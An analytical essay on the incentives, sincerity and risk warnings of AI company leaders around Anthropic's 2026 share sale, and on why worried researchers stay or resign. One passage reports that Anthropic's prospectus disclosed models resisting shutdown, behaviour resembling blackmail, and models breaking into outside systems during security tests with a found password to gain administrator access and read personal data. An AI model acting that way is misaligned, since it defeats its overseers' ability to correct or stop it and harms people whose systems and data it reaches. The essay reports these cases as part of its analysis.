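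The power of Anthropic's founders does not depend on how many shares they keep. Together they hold one special share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits. A founder can give away 98% of his stake and still help decide how to cast that vote (Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). The vote elects three of the company's seven directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, elects the other four (Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*). But the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

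Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over*, calculates that Anthropic's 5,300 employees held about $232 billion in shares and options at the offer price, or roughly $44 million each. The average is misleading because a few hundred early employees hold $100 million or more. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, quotes an estimate that up to 2,800 people have more than $10 million. So most of the people who know enough to tell Amodei that he is wrong have a fortune that depends on his being right, though at least one former OpenAI researcher was ready to lose his shares rather than promise not to criticise the company.

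Anthropic itself has committed about $900 billion to future spending, nearly all of it on computing, with about $70.7 billion due in the year after 30 September, according to Zinner. These commitments would make a long slowdown much harder to afford.

Altman, by contrast, said in an interview that he owns no OpenAI shares directly and has only "this tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment (summarised by Dina (2026) in *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). He now regrets having so small a stake, partly because people find it suspicious. He does have a large portfolio of other investments, and OpenAI's plans to go public will bring closer scrutiny of whether they conflict with his job (Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*).

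Fore reports that Musk was worth about $900 billion in November. His rocket company, SpaceX, owns xAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, and raised $75 billion when it went public in June. Hassabis works for Google, so his rewards are harder to see from outside.

Another billion dollars would hardly change how any of these men live. If money is biasing their judgement, it is more likely because they see it as a measure of success or a way to get things done than because they want to buy anything. Altman told an interviewer that he used to be very motivated by money but that there is no more "stuff" he wants. Asked whether he did the job for power, he said that this "would be closer to true", and then talked about wanting to do interesting, important work and leave a mark.

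### Control and being first

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public years of private messages among its founders. He sought $134 billion in damages, according to Legum, and a jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Each side chose documents that made the other look bad, so the selection is not neutral. Still, the founders wrote most of them to one another, without expecting a jury to read them.

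Altman and Musk wanted OpenAI to be first from the beginning. In June 2015 Altman proposed to Musk that its mission should be "to create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals, with safety as a "first-class requirement". A few months after the launch, Musk urged the other founders to offer higher pay, because without the best people they would "get whipped by Deepmind".

By 2017 OpenAI's founders were arguing about who would be in charge. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" of the for-profit company they were planning, but that this would change quickly. In his letter warning Musk and Altman about a dictatorship, Sutskever also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and how AGI fitted in with his political goals. That autumn Brockman asked in his diary, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

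None of this proves that ambition changed what anybody believed about AI. A person can want to run a company and also be right that he would run it more safely than the alternative. But the founders' fear of somebody else controlling AGI is the belief one would expect ambition to produce, and Musk objected to Hassabis having control while asking for it himself.

Amodei wrote in January that people at the front of the AI boom "should be willing to give away both their wealth and their power". The founders' pledge covers the wealth. The founders have given up some power by letting the trust choose most of the board, but the special share lets them keep much of it.

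### Do Amodei's proposals all suit Anthropic?

Karpf, a critic who has studied technology executives' manifestos for years, accepts that Amodei means what he says but doesn't say the same of Altman or Musk. He argues that Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public.

Karpf also cites the plan Amodei published in September. Amodei wanted outside evaluators with employee-like access inside every frontier company, common rules for AI companies in democracies, and coordination with China. Karpf thinks these ideas could be good in general, but that the details all benefit Anthropic. The government would require every company to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, and Anthropic could revise its own commitments if they got in the way.

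Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earn similar salaries from the same funders have the same interests as the staff, and those who earn a fifth as much will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after years of false accounts. The studies of auditors support him on this point, because being on the client's side was enough to shift professional judgement even when no money changed hands.

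The argument from Amodei's proposals is weaker, because they would match what Anthropic already does whether his motive is safety or profit. If he thinks a practice makes AI safer, he will adopt it at Anthropic and recommend it to everyone else. To tell the two motives apart, you need a proposal that would cost Anthropic more than its rivals, and a general slowdown is not an obvious example. It would cost every company money, but it would also protect whichever company is ahead, and Karpf thinks Anthropic was winning when Amodei asked for one.

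Amodei went ahead with the IPO two months after Karpf wrote. Altman, whom Karpf trusts less, ruled out a listing for 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*), but he had less to gain from one because he owned almost no shares.

Amodei's promise to give away most of his money is a fair reply to a charge of simple greed, even though he could change his mind. But a founder who intends to give away $16 billion has a strong charitable reason to want the shares to rise, and people can rationalize for a cause as easily as for themselves. Anthropic has also given 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, and the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half, so what the fund can do also depends on the company's growth.

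The other reply is that Amodei's estimate of the risk did not fall as his stake became more valuable. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at about 24 times as much when it listed. Someone talking himself into feeling safe would presumably have lowered the number. His estimates are good evidence that money has not made him dismiss the danger, though it may have done so with executives who compare AI to microwaves.

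But a high estimate of the risk doesn't undermine Amodei's reason for building, which depends on the difference Anthropic makes. The more dangerous AI is, the more important it seems to have a careful company at the front. Someone with his interests would have little need to play down the danger, and would be more likely to overrate his own company's care and underrate its effect on rivals. So if he is biased, the bias is probably in his judgment of those two things, which nobody has asked him to estimate.

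### Why founders would be hopeful even without bias

Founders of AI companies would tend to favor building AI even if self-interest had no effect on their reasoning, because people who think that's a mistake don't start AI companies. This selection effect can be large.

Suppose a new AI company would add 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. A thousand capable people each estimate the effect honestly, but the question is hard, so their estimates form a bell curve around the true value with a standard deviation of 4 points. Only those who believe their company would cut the risk by at least 2 points go ahead. About 160 people will, believing on average that they are cutting the risk by about 4 points, and all of them will be wrong even though they estimated it honestly.

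Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). If any one of several people can take a step alone, the person with the most optimistic estimate will take it. In the example, each person has about a 16% chance of going ahead. One such person probably wouldn't found the company, but with five there is a 58% chance that at least one of them does. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should defer more to the others' judgement. If most people who could have started such a company decided that it would do harm, a founder should take that as evidence against his own judgement.

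The leaders' published p(doom) estimates are ordinary or high among AI researchers, so they don't suggest that leaders were selected for low estimates. If selection is at work, it is on beliefs about how much difference a company makes, and no survey has measured those beliefs among researchers.

One way to tell selection from rationalization is to see whether a founder's views change as the money comes in. If selection explains his views, he held them before he had anything to gain, and they should stay roughly the same. If rationalization does, they should shift towards whatever suits the company. Altman talked less about extinction as OpenAI grew, which looks like rationalization, but he has since started talking about it again. Amodei moved towards favouring a slowdown this year, though one would expect a large shareholder to move the other way, unless he was thinking of the advantage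 a slowdown would give the leading company.

Taking away the founders' shares would not remove the selection effect, because the same hopeful people would still be in charge. Selection also continues after a company is founded. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, the average opinion among its staff became slightly more favourable to building.

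## Are the warnings a sales pitch?

A leader who rationalizes still believes what he says about the danger. Many critics suspect instead that leaders talk about extinction because it benefits them. Alexander, who tried to refute this suspicion in October 2026, noted that critics suggest different motives. It helps to consider each motive separately, because evidence against one may not count against another.

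### How frightening people might pay

Some people think the warnings are advertising, because they imply that AI capable of killing everyone must also be capable of routine business tasks such as processing invoices. Serazio holds a mild form of this view, and Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, wrote that the combination of AI's enormous risk and potential is in some ways Anthropic's "main selling point".

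In February 2019, OpenAI provided an early example when it announced a text generator called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. Those dangers are far less serious than extinction, but the decision brought GPT-2 far more press coverage than a research release normally gets. OpenAI released the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Amodei was a senior researcher at OpenAI at the time, and Alexander describes him as constantly insisting that its work was too dangerous to release. The caution may therefore have been sincere, even though it also attracted publicity.

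According to the distraction theory, newspaper coverage of extinction takes space from the harms AI already causes, such as copying artists' work or using up water. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, takes this view. After an open letter called for a pause in AI development in March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues similarly objected that it dwelt on imagined future minds and left out exploited workers and stolen data. Critics can hold this view without thinking that anyone planned the distraction. Others do think it was planned, and Obsolete reports that the Republican politicians Ted Cruz and JD Vance took up versions of an argument that critics on the left had popularized.

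The capture theory is that AI companies use fear to win rules that shut out competitors. David Sacks, an investor close to President Trump, has long accused Anthropic of using safety fears for political advantage, according to Direct Message News, and has challenged the company to slow down alone. LeCun makes the same accusation against the industry's leaders. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI start-ups, used an old comparison to cast the heads of AI companies as bootleggers. In that comparison, Baptists campaign against Sunday alcohol sales because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers quietly support them because a ban is good for business.

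The best evidence for this theory is that Altman asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models. Licences are expensive to get, so requiring them favours companies that already have lawyers and safety teams. David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker made a related point in *Open (For Business)* (2023), quoted in a reader's comment on Obsolete's article. OpenAI had argued that companies should not publish models above a certain threshold for anyone to copy. Few companies could build such a model, so the argument also advertised the power of OpenAI's own models.

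Sacks, LeCun and Andreessen all have interests in the technology industry, and strict rules could burden companies they care about. That gives them a reason to dismiss the warnings, but it doesn't make their criticism wrong.

### What a listener can learn from cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement that requires no sacrifice from the speaker and doesn't commit him to anything. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from it. In their model, one person knows something and tells a second person whatever he likes, and the second then makes a decision that affects them both. If they want the same decision, the speaker can tell the whole truth and the listener can believe him. The more their preferences differ, the vaguer the information the speaker can believably convey, until the listener can learn nothing from him.

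Suppose the danger from AI is a number from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely, and only the company knows it. The regulator wants rules exactly as strict as the danger requires. The company profits from rules that keep rivals out, so it always wants them 10 points stricter. If the regulator believed the company's reports, the company would report 50 when the truth was 40, and the regulator knows this, so it won't take the company's word.

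The company can still tell the regulator whether the danger is below or above 30, but nothing more precise. The regulator responds to "below" with rules at 15 and to "above" with rules at 65, the middle of each range. When the danger is exactly 30, the company would like rules at 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it has no preference between the two messages. At any other level of danger, it does better by telling the truth. If the company wanted rules 25 or more points too strict, the regulator could learn nothing from it.

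Hearing that the danger is "above 30" leaves the regulator with a range of 70 points, while "below 30" leaves only 30, so he learns less when the company gives the answer that suits it. A warning from a company that would profit from strict rules is weak evidence of danger, much weaker than the same warning from a company fighting those rules. The regulator isn't fooled, because he knows what the company wants and allows for it. The capture theory is therefore most plausible where lawmakers don't realise what the companies stand to gain, and Sacks has done a good deal to tell them.

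Nobody can be sure whether a real company is more inclined to exaggerate the danger or play it down, and it can do either without having to back up its claims. A company that wants looser rules has a reason to play the danger down. In 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta fought SB 1047, a California bill that Obsolete calls the first real attempt at binding safety rules in the United States, and Altman was saying very little about extinction that year.

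A bank considering an AI system can try it before buying, so it relies less on the seller's claims. Warnings may have helped convince customers in 2019, when few people had used a language model, but they add little now. A bank also wants a product that follows instructions, so a warning that the model might escape control may suggest that the model is capable, but it also gives the bank a reason not to buy it.

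Researchers who fear AI would like to work for a founder who fears it too, so a founder who doesn't could easily pretend to in order to hire them. But recruits eventually learn what he says when no customers are present, and they can leave and publish it. Coxon, who had reason to embarrass his former employers, said the fear was genuine. An employee at a leading company told Obsolete the same after talking privately with the people involved.

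A founder selling shares wants a high price, so investors trying to judge what the shares will earn learn little from his promises and more from his admissions.

A company that speaks in public addresses policymakers, customers and shareholders at once. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989) that this can make a speaker more believable, since a lie that pleases one listener may hurt him with another. If Amodei exaggerates the danger to win rules, he risks frightening customers and shareholders. That risk disappears if he can tell each audience a different story, so it matters whether investors heard the same warnings as everyone else.

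### The leaders were afraid before they had anything to sell

Alexander argues that experts with no company to promote are just as worried. He cites the surveys of researchers and the examples of Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for work on the methods behind modern AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn the public, and Bengio began campaigning the same year. LeCun, who isn't worried, is the only one of the three who runs an AI company. This is good evidence that the companies didn't invent the fear. It is weaker evidence about why a company repeats it, because in Andreessen's comparison the bootleggers profit from the Baptists' sincere campaign.

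The dates are harder for critics to explain. On 27 October 2013, Amodei met Yudkowsky and others to discuss the strategy of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worked on the danger from superintelligence. The published record is 62 pages long. OpenAI did not yet exist, and Amodei did not work in the technology industry or have an AI product to advertise.

Amodei was also worried about a race long before he could profit from slowing one down. On a podcast in July 2017, while an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said he feared an "arms race" in which companies would neglect safety to get there first, and he hoped to make them cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body modelled on NATO. Hedley remembered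 Brockman repeatedly asking, "How do we win?" Alexander takes this story from *The New Yorker*. The plan Amodei published in September 2026 looks a lot like Hedley's, so Amodei can hardly have invented it for the share sale.

Altman and Musk also voiced their fears before they had AI companies. Legg is a weaker example because he had already founded DeepMind when he gave his 2011 answer, though DeepMind then had nothing to sell to the public.

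Critics can reasonably reply that someone who has sincerely feared AI since 2013 may still choose when to mention it and how loudly, so the timing of the warnings matters. The years when Altman said little about the danger fit this argument, and so does the alarm of September 2026, which came just before Anthropic's share sale. But Coxon's resignation set off that alarm, and neither company chose when that happened.

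Alexander's remaining argument is that the supposed plots "would be incredibly dumb", and events after Coxon's resignation partly support him. Senator Bernie Sanders quoted the builders' own admissions when he promised a bill to ban superintelligence. Sacks said that Anthropic's share sale "must be paused" until someone had investigated the researcher's claims. The British politician Darren Jones called for a treaty, writing in a letter that some people saw the warnings as "marketing hype" but that governments had to step in either way, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. California has since sued OpenAI for, in Sanders's description, "knowingly" building models without safeguards, and an executive who has warned of the danger for years will find it hard to deny in court that he knew about it.

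Using warnings as a sales pitch could be risky without being foolish, however. Executives who had watched Congress do little for several years might have expected the warnings to do them no harm, and Anthropic still sold its shares on schedule.

### What Anthropic told its investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Buyers can sue if a prospectus misstates or omits something important, so misleading statements carry more legal risk for Anthropic there than anywhere else. The State of AI, a website that follows the industry, argued in September that playing down the danger could be the legally riskier course. Hubinger had already given a much blunter view publicly under his own name, and a shareholder suing the company could quote it.

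The sentence in Anthropic's IPO filing that dominated the news coverage says concerns "have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that sufficiently advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if companies build or run them without appropriate safeguards. Direct Message News prints the sentence in full. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) had reported the phrase about existential risk from a draft a month earlier.

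Press accounts made the sentence in Anthropic's S-1 stronger. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported a warning that the technology Anthropic sells could pose these risks. Anthropic wrote about advanced AI in general, and attributed the concern to unnamed people inside and outside the company. It did not say in that sentence that it shares the concern, and it gave no probability, though its chief executive has put the risk as high as 25%.

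After reading the filing, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" and trying to sound like a normal company. He complained that existential risk appears briefly and "only in the passive voice", and the sentence does omit who raised the concerns. He also thought Anthropic was understating its willingness to make sacrifices for safety, and five weeks later the company did delay a model on its own.

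Anthropic was blunter about dangers short of extinction. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026), a hostile but detailed reading, quotes a passage from outside the risk section in which the company itself says that misaligned AI could "cause large-scale harm through autonomous actions". Anthropic also disclosed that its models had tried to resist shutdown and had shown "behavior resembling blackmail". *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that four of Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no sign that the models were pursuing goals of their own. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

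A company would be unlikely to choose those details as advertising. Hearing that AI could one day threaten humanity may impress business customers, but hearing that the product has broken into strangers' computers is probably less likely to appeal to them.

Still, the filing is weaker evidence of belief than it looks. A company can be punished for leaving out a risk that later costs its shareholders money, but almost never for including one that comes to nothing. Lawyers therefore list even remote risks, and they would probably have included a sentence about existential risk even if the founders thought the chance was one in a thousand. The only claim in that sentence that could be plainly false is that people inside Anthropic had raised the concern, and Hubinger and Coxon had both done so in public.

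The length of the warnings proves little either. Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, against 38 in SpaceX's, and Mills counted 69,800 words, about four and a half times as many as Meta used. But those pages also cover the loss of key staff, a dispute with the Pentagon and local opposition to data centres. When Anthropic does discuss runaway AI, it usually ends with the harm to the company. In one passage Ortutay quotes, Anthropic warns that models that outpace safety measures could lead to "regulatory intervention, or reputational harm".

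Amodei gave investors a more cheerful message in person, promising them an "age of miracles", according to *Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range* (Dina, 2026), published two days before the shares began trading. Mowshowitz found that the business plan centered on using AI to improve AI, and that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals if this failed. Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI safety, accused the company of warning the public about this process while "boasting to prospective investors" that it was an advantage. In September, Amodei had cited AI improving AI as a reason to slow the whole industry down.

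A process can be both profitable and dangerous, so Amodei need not have lied to anyone. He told the public mostly about the danger and investors mostly about the profit, and this kind of tailoring weakens the protection Farrell and Gibbons described. But it also counts against the theory that the warnings are advertising, because Anthropic toned down its talk of extinction while selling more than $80 billion of its own shares.

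### How the market took it

The warnings did not scare buyers away. Anthropic had planned to charge between $70 and $78 a share but charged $83. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at about $97, 17% above the offer price, on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The planned range had valued the company at up to $1.4 trillion, well short of the $2 trillion some had suggested weeks earlier. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*, reported that AI shares were falling at the time, so the warnings may have had nothing to do with the lower figure.

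Buying Anthropic shares doesn't show that investors disbelieved the warnings or liked them. An investor who thinks there is a 25% chance of extinction still has to keep his money somewhere. Extinction would make government bonds as worthless as Anthropic shares, so it gives him no reason to prefer the bonds. The State of AI pointed out that in the outcome Hubinger describes, the portfolio isn't what is at risk. A smaller disaster, such as an attack by Claude that led to lawsuits and a ban, would hurt Anthropic's shareholders in particular, but investors could believe in that danger and still buy if the price were low enough to make up for it.

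### Whom the theories fit

The theory that the warnings are meant to distract from AI's present harms has the least support. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested for such a distraction effect in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about harms that AI already causes. Politicians and editors may divide their attention differently from people answering a survey. But nobody has produced evidence that any of these leaders talks about extinction to draw attention away from present harms.

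The warnings do work as advertising, but this is more a side effect than the reason for them. The advertising theory fits OpenAI in 2019 better than any company today, because customers can now see for themselves what the products do. It fits Musk badly, since he has become more relaxed about the risk while spending heavily on xAI. It fits Hassabis and Legg worst, because they work for a very rich company that has little to gain from frightening people.

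Regulatory capture is a more serious charge, particularly against Altman, who asked for licences in 2023 and whose company fought a binding bill the next year. Those positions are consistent if he wanted rules that would burden newcomers more than OpenAI, but also if he simply thought the bill was bad. Musk signed the open letter of March 2023, which asked every laboratory for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's newest model. He had registered xAI about two weeks earlier, and a pause would have helped it catch up. But in 2024 he supported SB 1047, which could have bound xAI as well.

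Amodei might gain from the rules he asks for, as Karpf says. But he was already asking for cooperation between companies in 2017, when he had no company to protect. His record shows more clearly than any other leader's that he didn't invent his fear for commercial gain. He could be sincere and still choose his words to suit his listeners, and the share sale suggests that he does.

Leaders who play down the danger should face the same suspicion. Huang would lose a great deal if governments acted on the warnings, and he gave up nothing by comparing AI to a microwave.

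## Why do worried researchers work at these companies?

Employees who fear AI face a smaller version of their leaders' choice. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns* that more than 1,300 people at frontier companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking for tools to deliberately slow down automated AI development. One signer, Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that works on overseeing AI systems, wrote in September that many staff "desperately want to slow down", and that he stays because he hopes his research will make extinction less likely. Employees' reasons for staying are also evidence of what their leaders believe, since staff hear executives talk in private.

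### The case for taking the job

A worried researcher can argue that the company will fill the job with or without her, and that the next candidate may care less about safety. This resembles the leaders' argument that rivals would build AI anyway, but it is easier to believe because a well-paid job at a famous company always has other applicants.

The argument that somebody else would do the job anyway also makes safety work look less valuable. Suppose a researcher would find ten serious faults a year in the company's models and the next-best candidate would find eight. By taking the post, she adds two. If she instead took a product job and brought the next release forward by ten days, where the other candidate would have managed eight, she would speed it up by two days. If the argument excuses most of the harm in the product job, it also removes most of the good in the safety job. She has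 a strong case for joining only if she is much better at safety work than the other applicants, or is willing to object when they would keep quiet.

Her next argument is about access. According to Marks, the companies have methods that nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but nothing that reliably makes them safe. He wrote that the plan, so far as there is one, is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align today's systems. If safety depends on how a company carries out that plan, the people doing the work are best placed to find mistakes in it. Outside evaluators see that work only when the company lets them.

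Insiders can also influence decisions. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, gives an example in *What should you do next?*, its advice for people who already work at frontier companies. OpenAI employees raised concerns publicly and privately about the company's political activities, and OpenAI responded with clarifications and commitments. The employees got a real result, but a company gives up much less by changing its political activities than by delaying a model.

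### What the company gains from worried staff

Safety research can make a product better, and so speed up the race. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Paul Christiano helped to develop at OpenAI. People compare a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Researchers hoped this would be a step towards AI that does what people intend. It also made chatbots pleasant and useful enough to sell to millions of people. Christiano defended the work in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, arguing that companies would have found other ways to make their models useful.

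Even a small speedup in AI development could outweigh the benefits of a researcher's safety work. Suppose one more year of preparation would lower the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, or roughly 0.014 points per day. A safety researcher whose technique also brings the next generation of models forward by one day must then remove more than 0.014 points of risk to do any net good. If the catastrophe were extinction, 0.014 points would be equivalent to an average of about 1.1 million deaths. Nobody can measure how much risk a single researcher removes or how much she speeds up development, so she has to guess both, and her wish to justify her job may bias her guesses.

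Her income makes that guess harder to trust. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that advises against joining, warns of the "oppressive weight of subtle and unsubtle incentives". It adds that one more researcher is unlikely to change much even if she resists them, and that a contract may stop her from sharing an important discovery outside the company.

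Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote in September that he would give up all his shares for a 1% better chance of humanity surviving, and that he expected many colleagues would too. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), which collected such posts, asked whether they would do so once the share sale brought in billions. Thomas may well mean it, but nobody can offer him that trade. In practice, he would be giving up a fortune for an effect too small to measure, and someone could refuse to do that while sincerely being willing to make the trade he described.

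Worried staff also make a company look responsible. Customers, recruits and lawmakers may reasonably think that a company is careful if it employs many people who worry about extinction, even if those people rarely change what it does.

In the August 2024 update of its review *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), 80,000 Hours calls a job at one of these companies an important option for someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe, but says the impact is hard to assess and some roles might be extremely harmful. Koehler (2023), who wrote the review with the 80,000 Hours team, thinks that the vast majority of jobs at these companies probably speed up AI, including many outside research and engineering. When 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) announced the update, they described their overall view as "it's complicated" and said that events in the year after the review first appeared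 had made them more worried about recommending such jobs.

The review's most useful advice is to be willing to leave if the work turns out to be harmful. That is hard to promise, because someone who joins at 25 with modest savings may have children, a mortgage and millions of dollars in shares by the time she has to decide.

### Leaving and speaking up

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that when an organisation goes wrong, its members can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Umoh applied this distinction to AI researchers in September 2026, arguing that those who stay keep their access and influence, while those who leave can speak freely. She added that the longer someone has taken part in work they later call dangerous, the harder it is to tell whether they are acting on principle or seeking absolution.

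Hirschman thought voice works best when the organisation has reason to fear exit. A manager listens to a researcher who might quit and would be hard to replace. 80,000 Hours tells current staff that this kind of influence "may disappear soon". Jacob Coxon described his last job at Anthropic as an effort to "automate" himself, which suggests one way that could happen. Once AI systems do most of the research, a company will lose little when a researcher quits.

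Leaving also can't protect a researcher from AI, since someone who quits Anthropic could still die with everyone else if its models escape control. Hirschman saw that people find it especially hard to leave an organisation whose harm would still reach them outside. As things get worse, they become more certain that they must stay to prevent the worst. His example was the American officials who privately doubted the Vietnam War but did not resign. Their colleagues came to expect their objections and could therefore discount them. A safety researcher who wants to know whether she is in the same position can ask which decisions her company changed because of her.

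### Three who left before Coxon

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and policy at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. At the time, OpenAI's exit papers required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, or else lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although by his account the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the news site *Vox* published the terms that May, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares. Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project and helped write its widely read scenario *AI 2027*.

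Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. He had helped to lead the team working on how to control superintelligence, to which the company had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured at the time of the promise. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. It is unclear how much money he gave up by leaving. Within weeks he had joined Anthropic to continue the research. Because he moved to another frontier company, his resignation is evidence about OpenAI's priorities rather than about whether a worried researcher should work at any frontier company. His move also fits Amodei's theory that a more careful company can attract staff from a less careful one.

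Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in June 2026, after trying to change a decision from inside. He opposed a deal with the Pentagon that, in his words, came "with no restrictions against killer robots or mass spying". He sent Demis Hassabis, then the company's chief executive and now its chair, 25 pages of contract language and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives who, Turner said, had not finished evaluating them when Google signed. This is Turner's side of the story, as reported in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026), and the dispute was about weapons and spying, not AI escaping control. But Turner had the advantages that people cite as reasons to stay, a detailed proposal and a chief executive who would receive it, and he still did not change the decision.

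People can also lose their jobs for speaking up. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust, an account they dispute.

### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

On 8 September 2026, Coxon, who was 27, announced in seven posts that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text, for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself and of "gambling with our lives".

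He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People at Anthropic, in his view, understood the stakes but had persuaded themselves that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to build superintelligence first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch "from a private company's Slack", meaning its internal chat. He argued that trying to solve alignment at top speed would be reasonable only for someone extraordinarily confident that no better path existed. Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives*, which quotes most of the posts, reports that he had moved to Anthropic partly because of its reputation for taking safety more seriously. After some months there, he concluded that no company could currently be trusted to build AI that outperforms people across a broad range of tasks.

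Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared that it would, because people under pressure to race have to cut corners. He thought an agreement between American companies had become more likely since the Hugging Face attack, but that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable. He asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to demand different conditions.

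He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, and told Axios that he had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI, a competitor, but his accusation also covered OpenAI. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he was leaving the industry.

Coxon had less experience at Anthropic than "three years" might suggest. He told Axios he had been there for four months, while *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post, cites a report that he joined only in July. According to paddo, *The Wall Street Journal* published an interview 18 minutes before Coxon's first post, so he had clearly planned the publicity. That doesn't make his announcement false, but it does mean he chose his timing and words carefully.

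His former colleagues' replies then made him much more believable. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, began his reply by saying Coxon was correct, and wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" In the same reply, he gave his estimate of over 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Anna Wang, who had worked at Google DeepMind before Anthropic, called the fear "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he didn't know how likely extinction was, but called the pace "frankly terrifying".

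The blogger paddo counted 169 million views of Coxon's first post by 13 September, compared with 6 million for Leike's resignation two years earlier. paddo's explanation is that this time nobody senior said the person leaving was wrong. The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's coming share sale must also have helped. Still, leaving and speaking up achieved more together than either had before. Coxon could not have shown on his own that his fear was common inside Anthropic, and Hubinger would have reached far fewer people if nobody had quit.

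Hubinger and Coxon agree about the danger and the lack of a plan. The Next Web interprets their choices as a disagreement over whether fear of a less careful rival justifies carrying on. Hubinger's post does not explain why he stays, though his work on alignment is an obvious reason. Coxon's job was to make models more capable, so he had less benefit to weigh against the harm. Both could therefore have chosen correctly, even though they share the same fears.

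Amodei said on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree". He had rejected a halt to training the day before, so he agreed about the danger but not about the ban Coxon thought might be necessary.

Coxon, Kokotajlo and Turner testified on 5 October before New York City Council, which was considering a package of AI bills. Coxon came voluntarily, but the council had to subpoena the other two. Coxon said that on the current path humanity was "more likely than not" to lose control of AI. This conditional estimate is much higher than Hubinger's figure for extinction. Coxon added that AI now writes most of the companies' code and that people "do not check it that carefully anymore".

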